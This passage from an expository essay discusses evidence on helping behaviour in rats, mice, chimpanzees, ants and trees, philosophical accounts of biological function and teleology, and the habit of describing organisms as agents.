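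Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening*, taught rats to open the door of a tube before any companion was involved. The rats then opened the door sooner and more often when a cagemate was inside than when the tube was empty. Since they had already learned to open it, a habit of opening doors cannot be the whole explanation, and the cagemate must have made opening it more worthwhile to them.

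### Relief of the helper's own distress

In the Science News article *He's no rat, he's my brother*, Matthew Campbell, a psychologist who studies empathy in chimpanzees, described the rats' position as "that rat's distress goes away and my distress goes away". The 2011 paper also leaves the rats' motive open, concluding that they free their cagemates to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". The free rats were probably not acting just to silence alarm calls, which turned up in only about 15 per cent of the recordings. A captive's smell or struggling could also upset them.

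Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016), in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, gave some rats midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. These rats freed cagemates trapped in a tube less than untreated rats did. They still opened the tube readily for chocolate, so the drug had not made them too drowsy or too slow to learn. Another drug, which blocks some of the body's stress reactions but does not enter the brain, had no effect on helping. It seems that a rat has to be somewhat upset by its companion's trouble before it will help, although drugs like midazolam may also affect social behaviour in other ways.

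In the same study, the team measured a stress hormone in 20 rats that had watched a trapped cagemate for 40 minutes without being able to free it. When these rats later had the chance to open the door, those with the largest hormone response helped least, and those with the smallest were the quickest and most consistent. If rats help only to relieve their own distress, one might expect the most upset to try hardest. The result does not rule out that motive, though, because very frightened rats tend to freeze.

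Batson had separated relief from concern by letting some students leave. In 2019, Joana Carvalheiro and colleagues did something similar with adolescent rats by adding a dark compartment, which rats prefer, where the free rat could get away from its trapped cagemate. All but one of the rats that could escape still learned to open the trapped rat's door, but they took longer than rats that could not escape. Relief may therefore have been only part of the motive. The rest need not have been concern, because a rat that wanted company would also come back out of the dark.

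Tests that use electric shocks have the same ambiguity. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which a rat could press either of two levers for food, but one lever also shocked its neighbour. Rats shifted towards the harmless lever. They were much less inclined to do so when the harmful lever gave three pellets and the harmless one gave a single pellet. Rats evidently dislike causing shocks, at least when avoiding it means giving up little food. But a rat might make these choices either because it cares about its neighbour or because it hates the sound of squealing.

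### Rats raised by another strain

Familiarity has a large effect on which rats get help. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) tested whether white rats would help trapped rats of their own strain (here, a breeding stock whose members are not genetically identical) and of a black-hooded strain. They also moved some white pups into black-hooded litters at birth and kept them away from other white rats until the test.

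| Free white rat | Trapped rat | Learned to free it |
|---|---|---|
| Raised normally | White cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Raised normally | White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Raised normally | Black-hooded cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Raised normally | Black-hooded stranger | 4 of 16 |
| Had lived for two weeks with another black-hooded rat | Black-hooded stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Fostered by black-hooded rats | Black-hooded stranger | 5 of 8 |
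| Fostered by black-hooded rats | White stranger | 1 of 8 |

White rats usually helped white strangers, but this preference does not seem to be inborn, because fostered rats helped the strain they had grown up with and ignored their own. The only fostered rat that freed a white stranger was also the only one in its group that had spent time with other white pups after its eyes opened.

This comparison is weak because each fostered group had only eight rats. The paper reports a p-value of 0.04, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 0.12. The fostered rats were also more anxious than the others, and the study had no comparison group fostered by its own strain. The rest of the table gives the conclusion more support. Across the groups, 34 of 47 rats freed a captive of a familiar strain, compared with 5 of 24 for an unfamiliar strain.

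In the wild, the rats that a young rat knows are usually its relatives. Fostering makes familiarity a misleading cue to kinship, much as a cuckoo chick in the nest misleads a warbler. The results do not identify the motive, because they would be the same whether a rat wanted the company of familiar rats, was upset by their distress or cared about them.

### Mice that tend unconscious companions

In 2025 several teams reported how mice respond to unconscious companions. Wenjian Sun and colleagues at the University of Southern California put mice with partners that were anaesthetised or dead. The mice sniffed and groomed the partner, and if it stayed unresponsive, they bit its mouth and pulled its tongue. They did this more to mice they knew, and stopped when the partner began to move. These actions opened the partner's airway and helped it regain consciousness sooner. Newspapers called the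 behaviour first aid, but the researchers used the more cautious term "reviving-like".

Faster recovery could explain why selection favoured the behaviour, but it is not evidence that a mouse is trying to help its companion recover. Sceptics suspect curiosity, and Ueno and colleagues had already noted that mice take an interest in cagemates that behave oddly. A mouse that pokes a strange object harder and harder until it reacts would do much of what the team saw. Curiosity explains less well why mice treated familiar partners more roughly. An unlearned response to a limp companion would explain this difference as well as concern does, and it would also fit the way the mice treated dead companions.

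A better test would separate what makes the partner react from what helps it recover. If an action made the partner twitch but slowed its recovery, a mouse that wanted its partner to recover should learn to stop, while a mouse that wanted a reaction should carry on.

### What chimpanzees do for one another

Researchers have also tested chimpanzees, our close relatives. *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members* (Silk, Brosnan and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees chose between two options. Both gave the chooser the same food, but only one also fed a chimpanzee in the next enclosure, so the chooser could help without giving up any food. As a control, the chimpanzees were given the same choice when the next enclosure was empty.

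Seven chimpanzees in Louisiana chose the generous option 56 per cent of the time when alone and 58 per cent when they had a neighbour. Eleven in Texas chose it 48 per cent of the time in both conditions. None of the 18 chose it significantly more often with a neighbour present. They were not choosing at random, since in trials where only one option fed the chooser, the Texas animals took it more than nine times in ten. The side or shelf the generous option was on affected their choices more than the neighbour's presence did.

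Other experiments found chimpanzees much more willing to help. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported in 2006 that three young chimpanzees handed their human caregiver objects she was reaching for but could not get. In 2007 Warneken and colleagues reported that chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda did the same for a person they did not know. They helped as often without a reward as with one, even when fetching the object took some effort. They also unfastened a door so that another chimpanzee could reach food.

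One possible explanation for these mixed results is that chimpanzees will help another reach a goal, especially when they can see the other trying, but do not think to give food away. But the food-choice results also vary. In 2011, Victoria Horner and colleagues found that seven females, choosing between coloured tokens, preferred the colour that got food for their partner as well as themselves.

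Some of the help may also have been accidental. A chimpanzee may fiddle with a peg because another chimpanzee is busy near it, and the peg happens to release food. Claudio Tennie, Keith Jensen and Josep Call tested this in 2016 by giving two groups the same action, which let a partner get food in one group and stopped the partner from getting any in the other. The chimpanzees did it regardless of the effect. This result is a serious problem for the door experiment, but it does not explain why a chimpanzee would hand a person the object they are reaching for.

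It accounts even less well for an experiment that Shinya Yamamoto and colleagues published in 2012. A chimpanzee had seven objects it could pass to a neighbour, who needed either a stick or a straw to get juice. The helper tended to pass the right tool when it could see the neighbour's problem, but generally failed to pick it out when a panel blocked its view. To choose correctly, it had to take account of what the neighbour was trying to do. The helpers mostly waited until they were asked, so they may have wanted to satisfy a request or end the pestering more than they wanted the neighbour to have juice.

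### Morgan's canon and its critics

Many of the sceptical arguments above rely on Morgan's canon, a rule that the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan stated in 1894. Under this rule, researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could lift the latch of the garden gate with his head and let himself out, as if he understood how latches worked. But Morgan had seen Tony first lift the latch by chance, while pushing his head between the railings. Over some weeks, the dog learned to go straight to the latch. The behaviour of Silva's rats at their empty box is another reason to consider simpler explanations.

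Critics object that "higher" and "lower" are hard to define. It is unclear, for example, whether a learned habit is lower than a wish for company. Elliott Sober has also questioned why the lower explanation should be preferred by default. Simon Fitzpatrick argued in 2008 that when two explanations both fit the evidence, researchers should suspend judgement until an experiment distinguishes between them.

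Denying that an animal has a mental state can also be a mistake. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the habitual denial of humanlike traits in other animals "anthropodenial". He argued that when closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar psychology causes the behaviour, since otherwise evolution must have produced the same behaviour twice by different means. In 2014, Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss added that researchers who assume an animal lacks empathy until overwhelming evidence shows otherwise will rarely attribute empathy wrongly but will often deny it wrongly. They argued that there is no general scientific reason to prefer the second error.

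De Waal's argument is strongest for chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated from ours only several million years ago. It has some force for rats, which share with us much of the brain and hormone system that mammals use in caring for young, but almost none for ants. Morgan later accepted explanations that appeal to a higher mental faculty if there was independent evidence that the species had it. There is some such evidence for rats. Charron and colleagues cite an analysis of many experiments which found that rats and mice freeze when they see another animal receive a shock, a sign that fear passes between them. So the reason to take empathy more seriously in rats than in ants comes from evidence other than the rescue itself.

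### Asking about several abilities at once

Part of the dispute is about what counts as empathy. Newen and colleagues argue that more experiments on rats will never show them to be either fully empathetic or not empathetic at all. They propose assessing each species on five dimensions. Three concern what the animal registers about another: its emotional state, its situation, and what it wants or believes. The other two are how flexibly the animal responds and how well it coordinates its behaviour with the other's. An animal is a candidate for empathy only if it registers another's emotional state and responds to it.

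In their example, a hungry rat frees its companion before going for the chocolate, but in the experiment they adapted, rats opened the companion's tube and the chocolate tube at about the same speed. The scheme is still useful because it separates abilities that the word "empathy" lumps together. Ants that rescue a snared ant target the thread holding it, yet nothing in the experiments suggests that the rescuers register an emotion. Rats do seem to register distress, and they learn an action that their ancestors never needed, but there is little sign that they work out what the captive wants. Yamamoto's chimpanzees were good at working out what another chimpanzee wanted.

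Newen and colleagues chose five dimensions that researchers can measure in behaviour, partly because an attitude of care is hard to observe in animals without language. The dimensions are sensible for comparing species, but they leave out the attitude that psychological altruism depends on, so an animal could score well on all five and still help only for its own comfort.

Signals, thresholds and unlearned responses would be enough to explain the ants' rescues and the mice's treatment of unconscious partners, though nobody has ruled out a motive. Rats have no inherited routine for opening a plastic door. They took days to learn to open it, and learned far more often when a companion was inside, so something about the release must have been worth the effort to them. The drug experiment and the soaked voles suggest that the companion's distress is part of the reason, and Silberberg's rats suggest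 that company is too. The best evidence here for an intention to help comes from chimpanzees that select the tool a neighbour needs, since their choices are hard to explain unless they represent the neighbour's goal. Concern for the other's own sake is not yet needed to explain any of these results, though it remains possible in rats and is more plausible in chimpanzees. A good way to look for it would be the test that Vasconcelos and colleagues asked for, in which helping means leaving the door shut.

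## What it means to say a trait is "for" something, and how such talk misleads

An ant may bite at a snare holding a nestmate without wanting anything, yet a biologist can still say that the biting is for freeing the nestmate. In everyday speech, "for" usually refers to somebody's purpose. A key is for the shed because whoever had it cut meant it to open the shed. When applied to an evolved trait, the word can accurately summarize the trait's history. The biting is for freeing captives if ants that bit at whatever held a nestmate saved more relatives than ants that did not, and the habit spread or persisted for that reason.

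Teleology is the practice of explaining something by the end it serves. *Teleonomy* (Dresow and Love, 2023) traces two versions of it to Plato and Aristotle. Plato described a craftsman who ordered the world to make it as good as possible. Aristotle, who did not invoke a craftsman, thought that animals have their parts because those parts suit their way of life. But he took each kind of animal as given, so he did not explain how a useful part came to exist. Natural selection does explain this. In 1874 the botanist Asa Gray praised Darwin for bringing natural science back to teleology, and Darwin answered that the remark "pleases me especially".

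### Pittendrigh's new word

In the decades after Darwin's death, some thinkers held that evolution strives towards greater complexity, and others that a vital force guides the growth of embryos. Biologists who rejected these ideas grew wary of any language that resembled them, including talk of purpose. Colin Pittendrigh, best known for his work on biological clocks, remarked in 1958 that some of his colleagues would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them.

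Pittendrigh thought this caution excessive and proposed the word "teleonomic" for systems directed towards an end. Biologists could then recognise that an organism's behaviour has a goal without "a commitment to Aristotelian teleology", by which he meant the idea that goals bring about their own means. On that view, fish have swim bladders because they need to float at a steady depth. Dresow and Love point out that Aristotle never made this mistake.

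Other biologists took up the word "teleonomy" but gave it different meanings. Pittendrigh had applied it to the whole organisation of living things, though not to evolution. Mayr restricted it to processes and behaviour controlled by a genetic program, such as a bird's migration. George Williams used it to name a field that would study what each trait is for. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod saw in every living thing a "project" of passing on the characteristics of its species, and he used the word for both that project and any structure that serves it. Mayr complained that Monod's teleonomy was indistinguishable from adaptation.

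Agreeing on a single meaning for the new word "teleonomic" would not have settled much either, because we would still need to know what makes something a goal. Someone who is unsure whether a bacterium that bursts is pursuing a goal will be just as unsure whether its bursting is teleonomic.

The word also left purpose explanations under suspicion when they needed to be understood. "Teleology" can refer to goal-directed behaviour, as when a hawk keeps adjusting its course to follow a dodging pigeon. It can also refer to a way of explaining things that have no goal, as when we say that a porcupine's quills are there because of what quills do. In the 1970s several philosophers showed that this kind of explanation does not put the effect before the cause, even though the quills exist before they deter anyone. A living porcupine has quills because earlier porcupines' quills deterred predators.

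Mayr insisted that biologists who ask why a trait exists mean "how come?" and not "what for?". Dresow and Love reply that when selection explains a trait, answering "how come?" also answers "what for?". They conclude that biologists can manage with the word "teleology", and that replacing it with "teleonomy" wrongly suggests that purpose explanations are unscientific.

### What makes an effect a function

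In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing is whatever it does that explains why it is there. On this view, the heart's function is to pump blood because that explains why we have hearts. But the definition covers too much. Christopher Boorse imagined a laboratory hose that springs a leak, releasing a gas that knocks out the scientist who would have mended it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, but releasing gas is not its function.

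Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) excluded such cases by tying function to inheritance and selection. Their versions differ in detail, but the central idea of this "selected-effects" account is that

the function of a trait is the effect by which earlier instances of it raised their bearers' inclusive fitness, and because of which selection spread or maintained it.

The leak has no function, because it inherited nothing from earlier leaks. Hearts descend from earlier hearts. Despite Fodor's doubts ("How natural selection differs from planning"), selection kept them because they pump, not because they make noise, so only pumping is a function. Doctors now save lives by listening to the noise, but that is not why hearts make it.

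The philosopher Robert Cummins objected that traits do not evolve because of their functions. Selection requires differences between variants, but competing hearts all pump. A function that all the variants share cannot explain why some were selected over others. Kampourakis (2020), in *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education*, presents this as the main challenge to the historical view.

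Suppose one variant of the heart moved 5 litres of blood a minute and another 4.5, and animals with the first left more offspring because their tissues got more oxygen. Both hearts pumped, so the objection is correct that pumping alone did not separate them. But selection favoured the first heart because it pumped more, and that is enough to make pumping the effect it was selected for. Pumping also helps to explain why working hearts are still common, since mutations keep producing faulty hearts and selection keeps removing them. Cummins's point does hold for origins, because the first simple heart cannot have arisen because of anything earlier hearts did.

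On the "causal-role" account that Cummins offered in 1975, a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of a larger system. The heart's function in the circulation is to pump, because pumping is part of how the body gets oxygen to its tissues. This account doesn't depend on the part's history, which suits physiologists, who often work out what an organ does without knowing how it evolved.

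Critics find this too generous, because by this standard a heap of rocks could have the function of widening a river delta, and a mutation could have the function of promoting a tumour. Cummins's defenders can accept both examples. A causal-role function isn't meant to benefit anyone or to explain why the part exists, and a cancer researcher has good reason to ask what role a mutation plays in a tumour. Cummins added that such an analysis is worth doing only when it explains a complicated ability by much simpler ones, which is barely true of the rocks.

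| | Selected-effects account | Causal-role account |
|---|---|---|
| The heart's pumping | Its function | Its function in the circulation |
| The heart's noise | No function | No function in the circulation, but a role in diagnosis |
| A heart too damaged to pump | Still has the function of pumping, and fails at it | Pumps nothing, so has no such function |
| A mutation that promotes a tumour | No function | A role in the tumour's growth |

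Kampourakis reports that philosophers have since suggested combining the two accounts, which answer different questions. In slime moulds, the substance DIF-1 has a causal role in turning cells into stalk, which experiments in a dish can establish. Saying that the stalk is for lifting the spores adds a claim about which ancestors left more descendants, and that claim needs different evidence.

### Four mistakes

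The most common mistake is to think that organisms develop a trait because they need it. Kampourakis gives the example of a population of green and brown beetles that becomes entirely brown in a brown landscape. This happens by selection, because birds eat more of the green beetles. People often say instead that the beetles turned brown because they needed to hide. That explanation leaves out the beetles that were eaten and the brown ones that were there from the start.

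Organisms do not always evolve the traits they need. Sharks and dolphins both need oxygen while they swim, but sharks have gills, while dolphins must surface to breathe because they descend from land animals with lungs. Kampourakis recalls a documentary in which two orcas separated a newborn grey whale from its mother and pushed it under until it drowned. Gills would have saved the calf, but whales do not have them. Likewise, a colony's need for protection against disease cannot by itself produce a pupa that gives off a warning scent.

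A related mistake is to place the cause in the future, as in saying that bacteria mutate in order to become resistant. Joshua and Esther Lederberg tested this idea in 1952. They grew bacteria on a plate, pressed a piece of velvet onto it, and used the velvet to print the same pattern of bacteria onto several new plates containing a virus that killed most of them. Resistant colonies appeared in matching positions on the new plates. The resistant bacteria must therefore have been on the original plate before any of them were exposed to the virus.

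Treating every useful effect as a function is also a mistake. Williams pointed out in 1966 that a fox walking through deep snow to a henhouse leaves a path that makes its next visit easier. The fox's feet are for walking, and they pack the snow only because the fox is heavy. The same applies when the effect helps another animal. A dead ant's smell helps its nestmates find and remove the body, but decaying woodlice give off similar fatty acids, so nothing suggests that the smell evolved for this. The infected pupa's scent is more likely to have evolved for its effect on workers, because pupae produce it only when workers are there to respond.

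People make their biggest mistake when they infer a wish to help from a benefit. Animals breathe the oxygen that trees release, but that oxygen is a by-product of photosynthesis. Microbes were releasing oxygen long before there were animals, so trees do not make it for us in any sense. Even when a trait's function is to benefit another organism, as is probably true of the pupa's scent, this does not imply that the organism with the trait wishes to help.

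### Who reasons this way

Children use purposes to explain far more than animals and tools. In 1999 the psychologist Deborah Kelemen asked American schoolchildren why certain prehistoric rocks were pointed. They could choose a physical explanation, that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time, or a purpose, such as that animals could scratch themselves when they itched. Children tended to prefer the purpose, while adults preferred the physical explanation.

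Children do not give everything a purpose, however. Kampourakis describes a study in which Frank Keil asked 7- and 8-year-olds why plants and emeralds are green. The children could answer that being green helps there to be more of them, or that they are made of tiny green parts. Most chose the first answer for plants and the second for emeralds. They may have found it easier to imagine a use for a pointed rock than for a green stone.

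Adults seem to keep some of the habit. In 2009 Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset asked undergraduates to judge whether explanations were correct, giving some of them only about three seconds for each. The hurried students accepted more false purpose explanations, such as that the sun gives off heat because warmth nurtures life. They did not accept more false physical ones, such as that hills form because floodwater freezes, so hurrying did not increase errors of every kind.

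Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston repeated the test in 2013 with physical scientists from leading American universities. The scientists accepted fewer false purpose explanations than students or other adults their age, but they too accepted more under time pressure. Humanities scholars did about as well as the scientists, so the advantage may come from long education rather than from training in science.

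Kelemen and her colleagues conclude that people explain things by purpose by default, and that education suppresses this tendency without removing it. The experiments are also consistent with a weaker conclusion. Warmth does nurture life, and a person with three seconds to answer may respond to that truth and overlook the word "because". The claims about hills and frozen floodwater have no comparable true part.

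Biology students also reason from need. Beth Bishop and Charles Anderson (1990) asked 110 American college students questions such as how cheetahs came to run so fast if their ancestors were much slower. Many answered that cheetahs had needed speed to catch prey. They described every cheetah getting gradually faster, whereas a biologist would describe fast cheetahs becoming more common. Students who had taken more biology did no better.

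In 2015 John Coley and Kimberly Tanner asked 137 undergraduates whether they agreed with six common misconceptions about biology, and why. Both biology majors and other students often agreed, and often gave intuitive reasons, including appeals to purpose. Particular intuitions were more strongly linked to particular misconceptions among the biology majors. Perhaps their courses had led them to use these intuitions more often, but a survey taken at one time cannot show whether that is the reason.

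M. Elizabeth Barnes and colleagues (2017) followed students through a semester of evolutionary medicine. Students who accepted fewer unwarranted explanations based on purpose at the start learned more about natural selection, whereas religiosity and acceptance of evolution did not predict how much they learned. This is a correlation, and some other ability could explain both results. Still, the findings suggest that a student can accept evolution and misunderstand how it works.

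### Is the purpose word at fault?

Kampourakis thinks the error lies in how students explain a trait's existence, not in purpose talk itself. Teachers have often treated the talk as the error, and he says that he once did too. The sentence "We have hearts in order to pump blood" can be correct, depending on the explanation behind it. A student might think that somebody designed hearts to pump, that we have hearts because we need them, or that hearts persisted because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. Only the last of these is true, and a teacher cannot tell from the sentence which one the student has in mind.

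Kampourakis therefore recommends asking students why the purpose explanation holds, and comparing organisms with things people make. Aircraft have wings in order to fly because engineers intended it, and no engineer would give an airliner wings that could not lift it, yet ostriches have wings that cannot lift them. Kampourakis admits that nobody has yet shown that students can learn the distinction this way. He also suggests that teachers present all functions as products of selection, although he knows that some are not. Students might then replace one misconception with another by assuming that every useful trait was selected for its present use.

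The results of Barnes and colleagues do not count against Kampourakis's view, because the explanations their students accepted were unwarranted. A test of his view would have to compare students who say "in order to" and mean selection with students who avoid the phrase.

Others would rather drop purpose talk altogether. Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, calls this position an "error theory" and attributes it to Mayr. On this view, Mayr's warbler flies south because its ancestors' inherited program led to successful reproduction, and saying that it also has a purpose describes nature falsely. Woodford thinks philosophers of biology probably more often hold a milder position, that purpose talk is literally untrue but useful because the full causal story is too long to keep repeating. Some biologists defend a third view, that organisms really do have goals ("Whether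 genes and organisms should be described as agents").

Kampourakis has the better argument about hearts. If "for pumping" means that hearts persisted because they pumped, the statement is true, and banning it would remove a convenient way to say so. The case for avoiding such language is stronger for helping behaviour. "In order to" is harmless when describing a heart, because nobody supposes that a heart wants to pump. But a monkey that calls "in order to warn its group" might have that motive, so the phrase is as ambiguous as "to save the colony".

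### Mother trees

The roots of most trees live in partnership with fungi, which bring them nutrients from the soil and take carbon from them as sugars. If one fungus grows on the roots of several trees, its threads join them in a common mycorrhizal network, popularly called the wood wide web. The forest ecologist Suzanne Simard made these networks famous with her memoir *Finding the Mother Tree* (2021), in which large old trees are the hubs. In popular versions of the story, mother trees recognise their own seedlings, feed them through the fungus and warn them of danger. Jones, Hoeksema and Karst (2023), in *Where the ‘Wood-Wide Web’ Narrative Went Wrong*, write that the story has led some experts to rethink the place of altruism in human society.

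The same three ecologists, all specialists in forest fungi, reviewed the field evidence in 2023. They judged it too sparse and too variable to show that the networks are widespread in forests, or that seedlings generally do better because of resources received through them. They found no peer-reviewed evidence that mature trees favour their own offspring. They also reported that unsupported statements about the networks had doubled in the scientific literature over 25 years.

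In the best-known experiment, from 1997, Simard and colleagues gave young paper birches and Douglas-firs carbon dioxide labelled with different isotopes of carbon, and later found carbon from each species in the other. They also planted western redcedar, which has a different type of fungus from the birches and firs and so could not join their fungal network. Simard, Ryan and Perry (2025), in *Response to questions about common mycorrhizal networks*, report that the cedars received 18 per cent as much carbon as passed between the other two species. They infer that some carbon leaked through the soil but most travelled through the fungi.

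Karst and her co-authors suggested that cedar roots might just absorb less of the sugar leaked into the soil. Simard and colleagues find this unlikely because the cedars were as vigorous as their neighbours. That makes a large difference in root growth less plausible, but a healthy cedar could still be worse at absorbing leaked sugars. The experiment therefore supports transfer through fungi without proving it. It is not evidence that parents feed their young, because birches and Douglas-firs are different species.

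Simard and colleagues make several other complaints about the review. The review traced the citations of 18 influential papers and counted each paper once for every year since its publication, which produced a sample of more than 270. If the analysis treated these as independent, it made the trend in citations look more certain than it was. This error would not affect the review's judgement of the experiments.

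A more serious complaint is that the review left out research on how seedlings establish near mature trees. Seedlings often pick up their fungi from the roots of older trees, and Simard and colleagues report that Douglas-fir seedlings that fail to do so die within three or four months. The reviewers excluded these studies because the studies cannot separate the benefit of having fungi from the benefit of being connected to another tree. Growing near an old tree may well help a seedling. But the old tree has fungi on its roots because they supply it with nutrients, and an unrelated seedling could pick them up as easily as the tree's own offspring. Like the fox's path, the help may be an effect of the partnership and not part of its function.

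Simard and colleagues also reply that "mother tree" was a metaphor for a well-connected old tree, meant for the general public, and that Simard has never said that trees are altruistic. It is fair to expect critics to address what a scientist wrote, but the metaphor still suggests more than connection, because a mother has offspring and usually looks after them. Like the mother who nurses her sick child, a tree that fed its own seedlings would not be a biological altruist if this increased the number that survived. A tree that fed unrelated neighbours would be one if this left it with fewer surviving offspring of its own.

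Simard and colleagues cite experiments in which Douglas-firs responded differently to relatives and non-relatives. Large trees are hard to label with isotopes in a forest, so in one experiment the researchers grew older "nurse" trees and younger seedlings together in a greenhouse. The results are a reason to study mature trees in forests, but they can't replace such a study.

There is wider evidence that plants respond to kin. *A Meta-Analysis of Response Strategies and Interfering Factors of Kin Recognition* combined 104 studies and found that plants grew smaller root systems beside relatives than beside non-relatives. The question is still open, since *Advances in Plant Species Recognition Mediated by Root Exudates* describes work on kidney beans in which roots grew mainly according to how resources were distributed in the soil. Competing less with relatives is also different from sending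 them food.

Later experiments have made the movement of carbon more credible and the maternal interpretation less so. *Belowground carbon transfer across mycorrhizal networks among trees*, a reply to the 2023 review, supports its warning against over-interpretation but maintains that laboratory and field studies have demonstrated transfer. In *Context-dependent effects of below-ground carbon transfer* (2024), carbon passed from sunlit pines to shaded oaks. The oaks benefited in stored carbohydrates but not in growth, and the other pairings of pines and oaks showed no such benefit. The University of Göttingen's *Are trees exchanging carbon via a wood wide web?* reports that carbon from young beeches reached nearby fungi, though fungi may keep the carbon they receive.

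Carbon can also reach plants that trees have no evolutionary reason to feed. *Mycorrhizal network* describes a laboratory system in which pine seedlings shared a fungus with three kinds of orchid. Carbon moved in both directions in two of the three pairings, but the net flow was from pine to orchid in all three. Some plants no longer photosynthesise and live on carbon from fungi, and Merckx (2024), in *Mycoheterotrophy in the wood wide web*, suggests using them to study transfers between plants. *Partial mycoheterotrophy* (2026) reports recent evidence that some green plants take carbon from fungi too. In such cases the receiving plant and the fungus may explain the flow, and the tree that made the sugar need not have evolved to give it away.

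The idea that trees warn one another starts from better evidence. When caterpillars attack a tomato plant in the laboratory, other tomato plants on the same fungal network produce more defensive enzymes. But in *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* (2025), Scott, Kiers and West found that selection would rarely favour a plant that warns its neighbours.

Suppose three plants compete to fill the places around them with seedlings. One is under attack and makes 60 seeds. Each neighbour will make 80 if the attack reaches it without warning, or 100 if it is warned. If the attacked plant gives no warning, it can expect 60 of every 220 places, or 27 per cent. If warning its neighbours reduces its own seeds to 58, it can expect 58 of every 258, or 22 per cent. As in Peter Taylor's model, selection does not favour the warning even among relatives if they compete for the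 same places. If all three plants were genetically identical, their seedlings would fill every place with or without the warning.

Scott and colleagues found that warnings could evolve if plants directed them to relatives, or if the relatives they warned were not also their competitors. Researchers still dispute whether plants can direct warnings to kin, and Scott and colleagues doubt that the second condition is common in plants. They offer two other explanations for what happens to the tomatoes.

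| What alerts the neighbours | Why it could persist | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| A signal from the attacked plant | Warned relatives gain, and do not crowd out the plant's own offspring | Warning relatives |
| A cue, such as chemicals that leak from damaged leaves | Suppressing it would cost the plant too much | Nothing, as far as the neighbours are concerned |
| A signal from the fungus, which detects the attack | Healthier plants supply the fungus with more carbon | Protecting the fungus's supply of carbon |

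All three would produce the same enzymes in the same neighbouring plants, so we cannot tell from the neighbours' benefit which is correct. Simard and colleagues wrote that critics of network research ought to offer more probable explanations of its findings. Scott and colleagues did so for warnings in a paper published the same day.

They also use a metaphor when they call plants the fungi's "trade partners". The University of Alberta's *Are plants and fungi trading carbon for nutrients?* (2024) reports research that finds the comparison with a market flawed. The fungal explanation can hold without that comparison. It requires healthier plants to supply more carbon to the fungus, whether or not anything like payment takes place.

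### Rewriting a purpose sentence

Kampourakis sets out the reasoning behind a legitimate purpose explanation in five steps. Brown colour is present in the beetles, it conceals them, concealment is an advantage, selection therefore favours brown, and so concealment is the reason the colour is there. These steps do not mention what the brown beetles competed against or how the colour passed to their offspring. A writer who wants to test a sentence about helping can add both:

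1. Variation: name the trait, and what some ancestors did or had instead.
2. Inheritance: state how the difference reached the next generation. If the helper is sterile, this has to be through its relatives.
3. Reproduction: name the trait's effect, and state whose reproduction it raised and whose it lowered.
4. Join these in a sentence in the past tense, in which the trait spread or persisted because of that effect.
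5. Remove any word that implies foresight or desire. If the animal may have a motive, describe it in a separate sentence with its own evidence.

The sentence "The infected pupa gives off a scent to save its colony" can be restated without implying purpose. Pupae vary in whether their scent changes when they are fatally infected. Worker pupae have no offspring, so this difference must be inherited through the queens and males of their family. Workers destroy a pupa whose scent has changed before it becomes infectious, which lets the colony raise more young queens and males, and the pupa loses almost no reproduction of its own. The sentence then becomes "Ant families in which fatally infected pupae changed their scent lost fewer members to disease and left more fertile descendants, who inherited the tendency, so it became common."

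The new sentence is longer, but it is easier to see what evidence would support it. Dawson and colleagues' experiments provide evidence about the effect of the scent and when pupae produce it. The researchers did not measure inherited differences between families or count the queens and males each family produced, so those parts of the sentence remain inferences.

"The mother tree sends carbon through the network to feed her seedlings" is harder to justify. Trees would have to differ in how much carbon they pass to their own seedlings, and nobody has shown that mature trees in a forest do, let alone that they inherit the difference. The seedlings' gain would also have to exceed what the tree lost by giving up the carbon, including any loss from feeding its competitors. The evidence supports a more modest claim: "Trees that formed partnerships with fungi obtained more nutrients and left more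 offspring, so the partnership persisted, and some of the carbon that the fungi take from a tree may end up in its neighbours." In this version, the seedlings may still benefit, but their benefit is not the reason the carbon moves.

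## Whether genes and organisms should be described as agents

The sentence about the mother tree went beyond saying what a trait was for and described the tree as an agent. In *Agential thinking*, Veit (2021) defines this habit as modelling something as making choices to achieve a goal. Biologists who study helping often do this, saying that slime moulds cheat and genes compete. They can usually rewrite such sentences without describing anything as an agent, which raises the question of why they keep them. Some regard agent talk as a useful fiction and others as a dangerous one, while a growing number hold that organisms really are agents.

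### Predicting what a rational wasp would do

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of the useful fiction. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and look for its best move. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

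Treating an organism as an agent can work well, as it does for the wasps in Hamilton's work on sex ratios. Suppose a wasp has 4 eggs to lay in a fly pupa where another wasp has already laid 2 sons and 18 daughters. All the young will mate there before the daughters leave to found families. If the second wasp lays one son and three daughters, her daughters will found 3 families, and her son, one of three males, will father a third of all 21, for a total of 10. If she lays three sons and one daughter, she gets 1 family through her daughter and three fifths of all 19 through her sons, for a total of 12.4. A rational wasp that wanted grandchildren would lay mostly sons here, but mostly daughters in a fresh pupa. John Werren reported in 1980 that wasps arriving second do lay a higher proportion of sons, especially when they lay few eggs.

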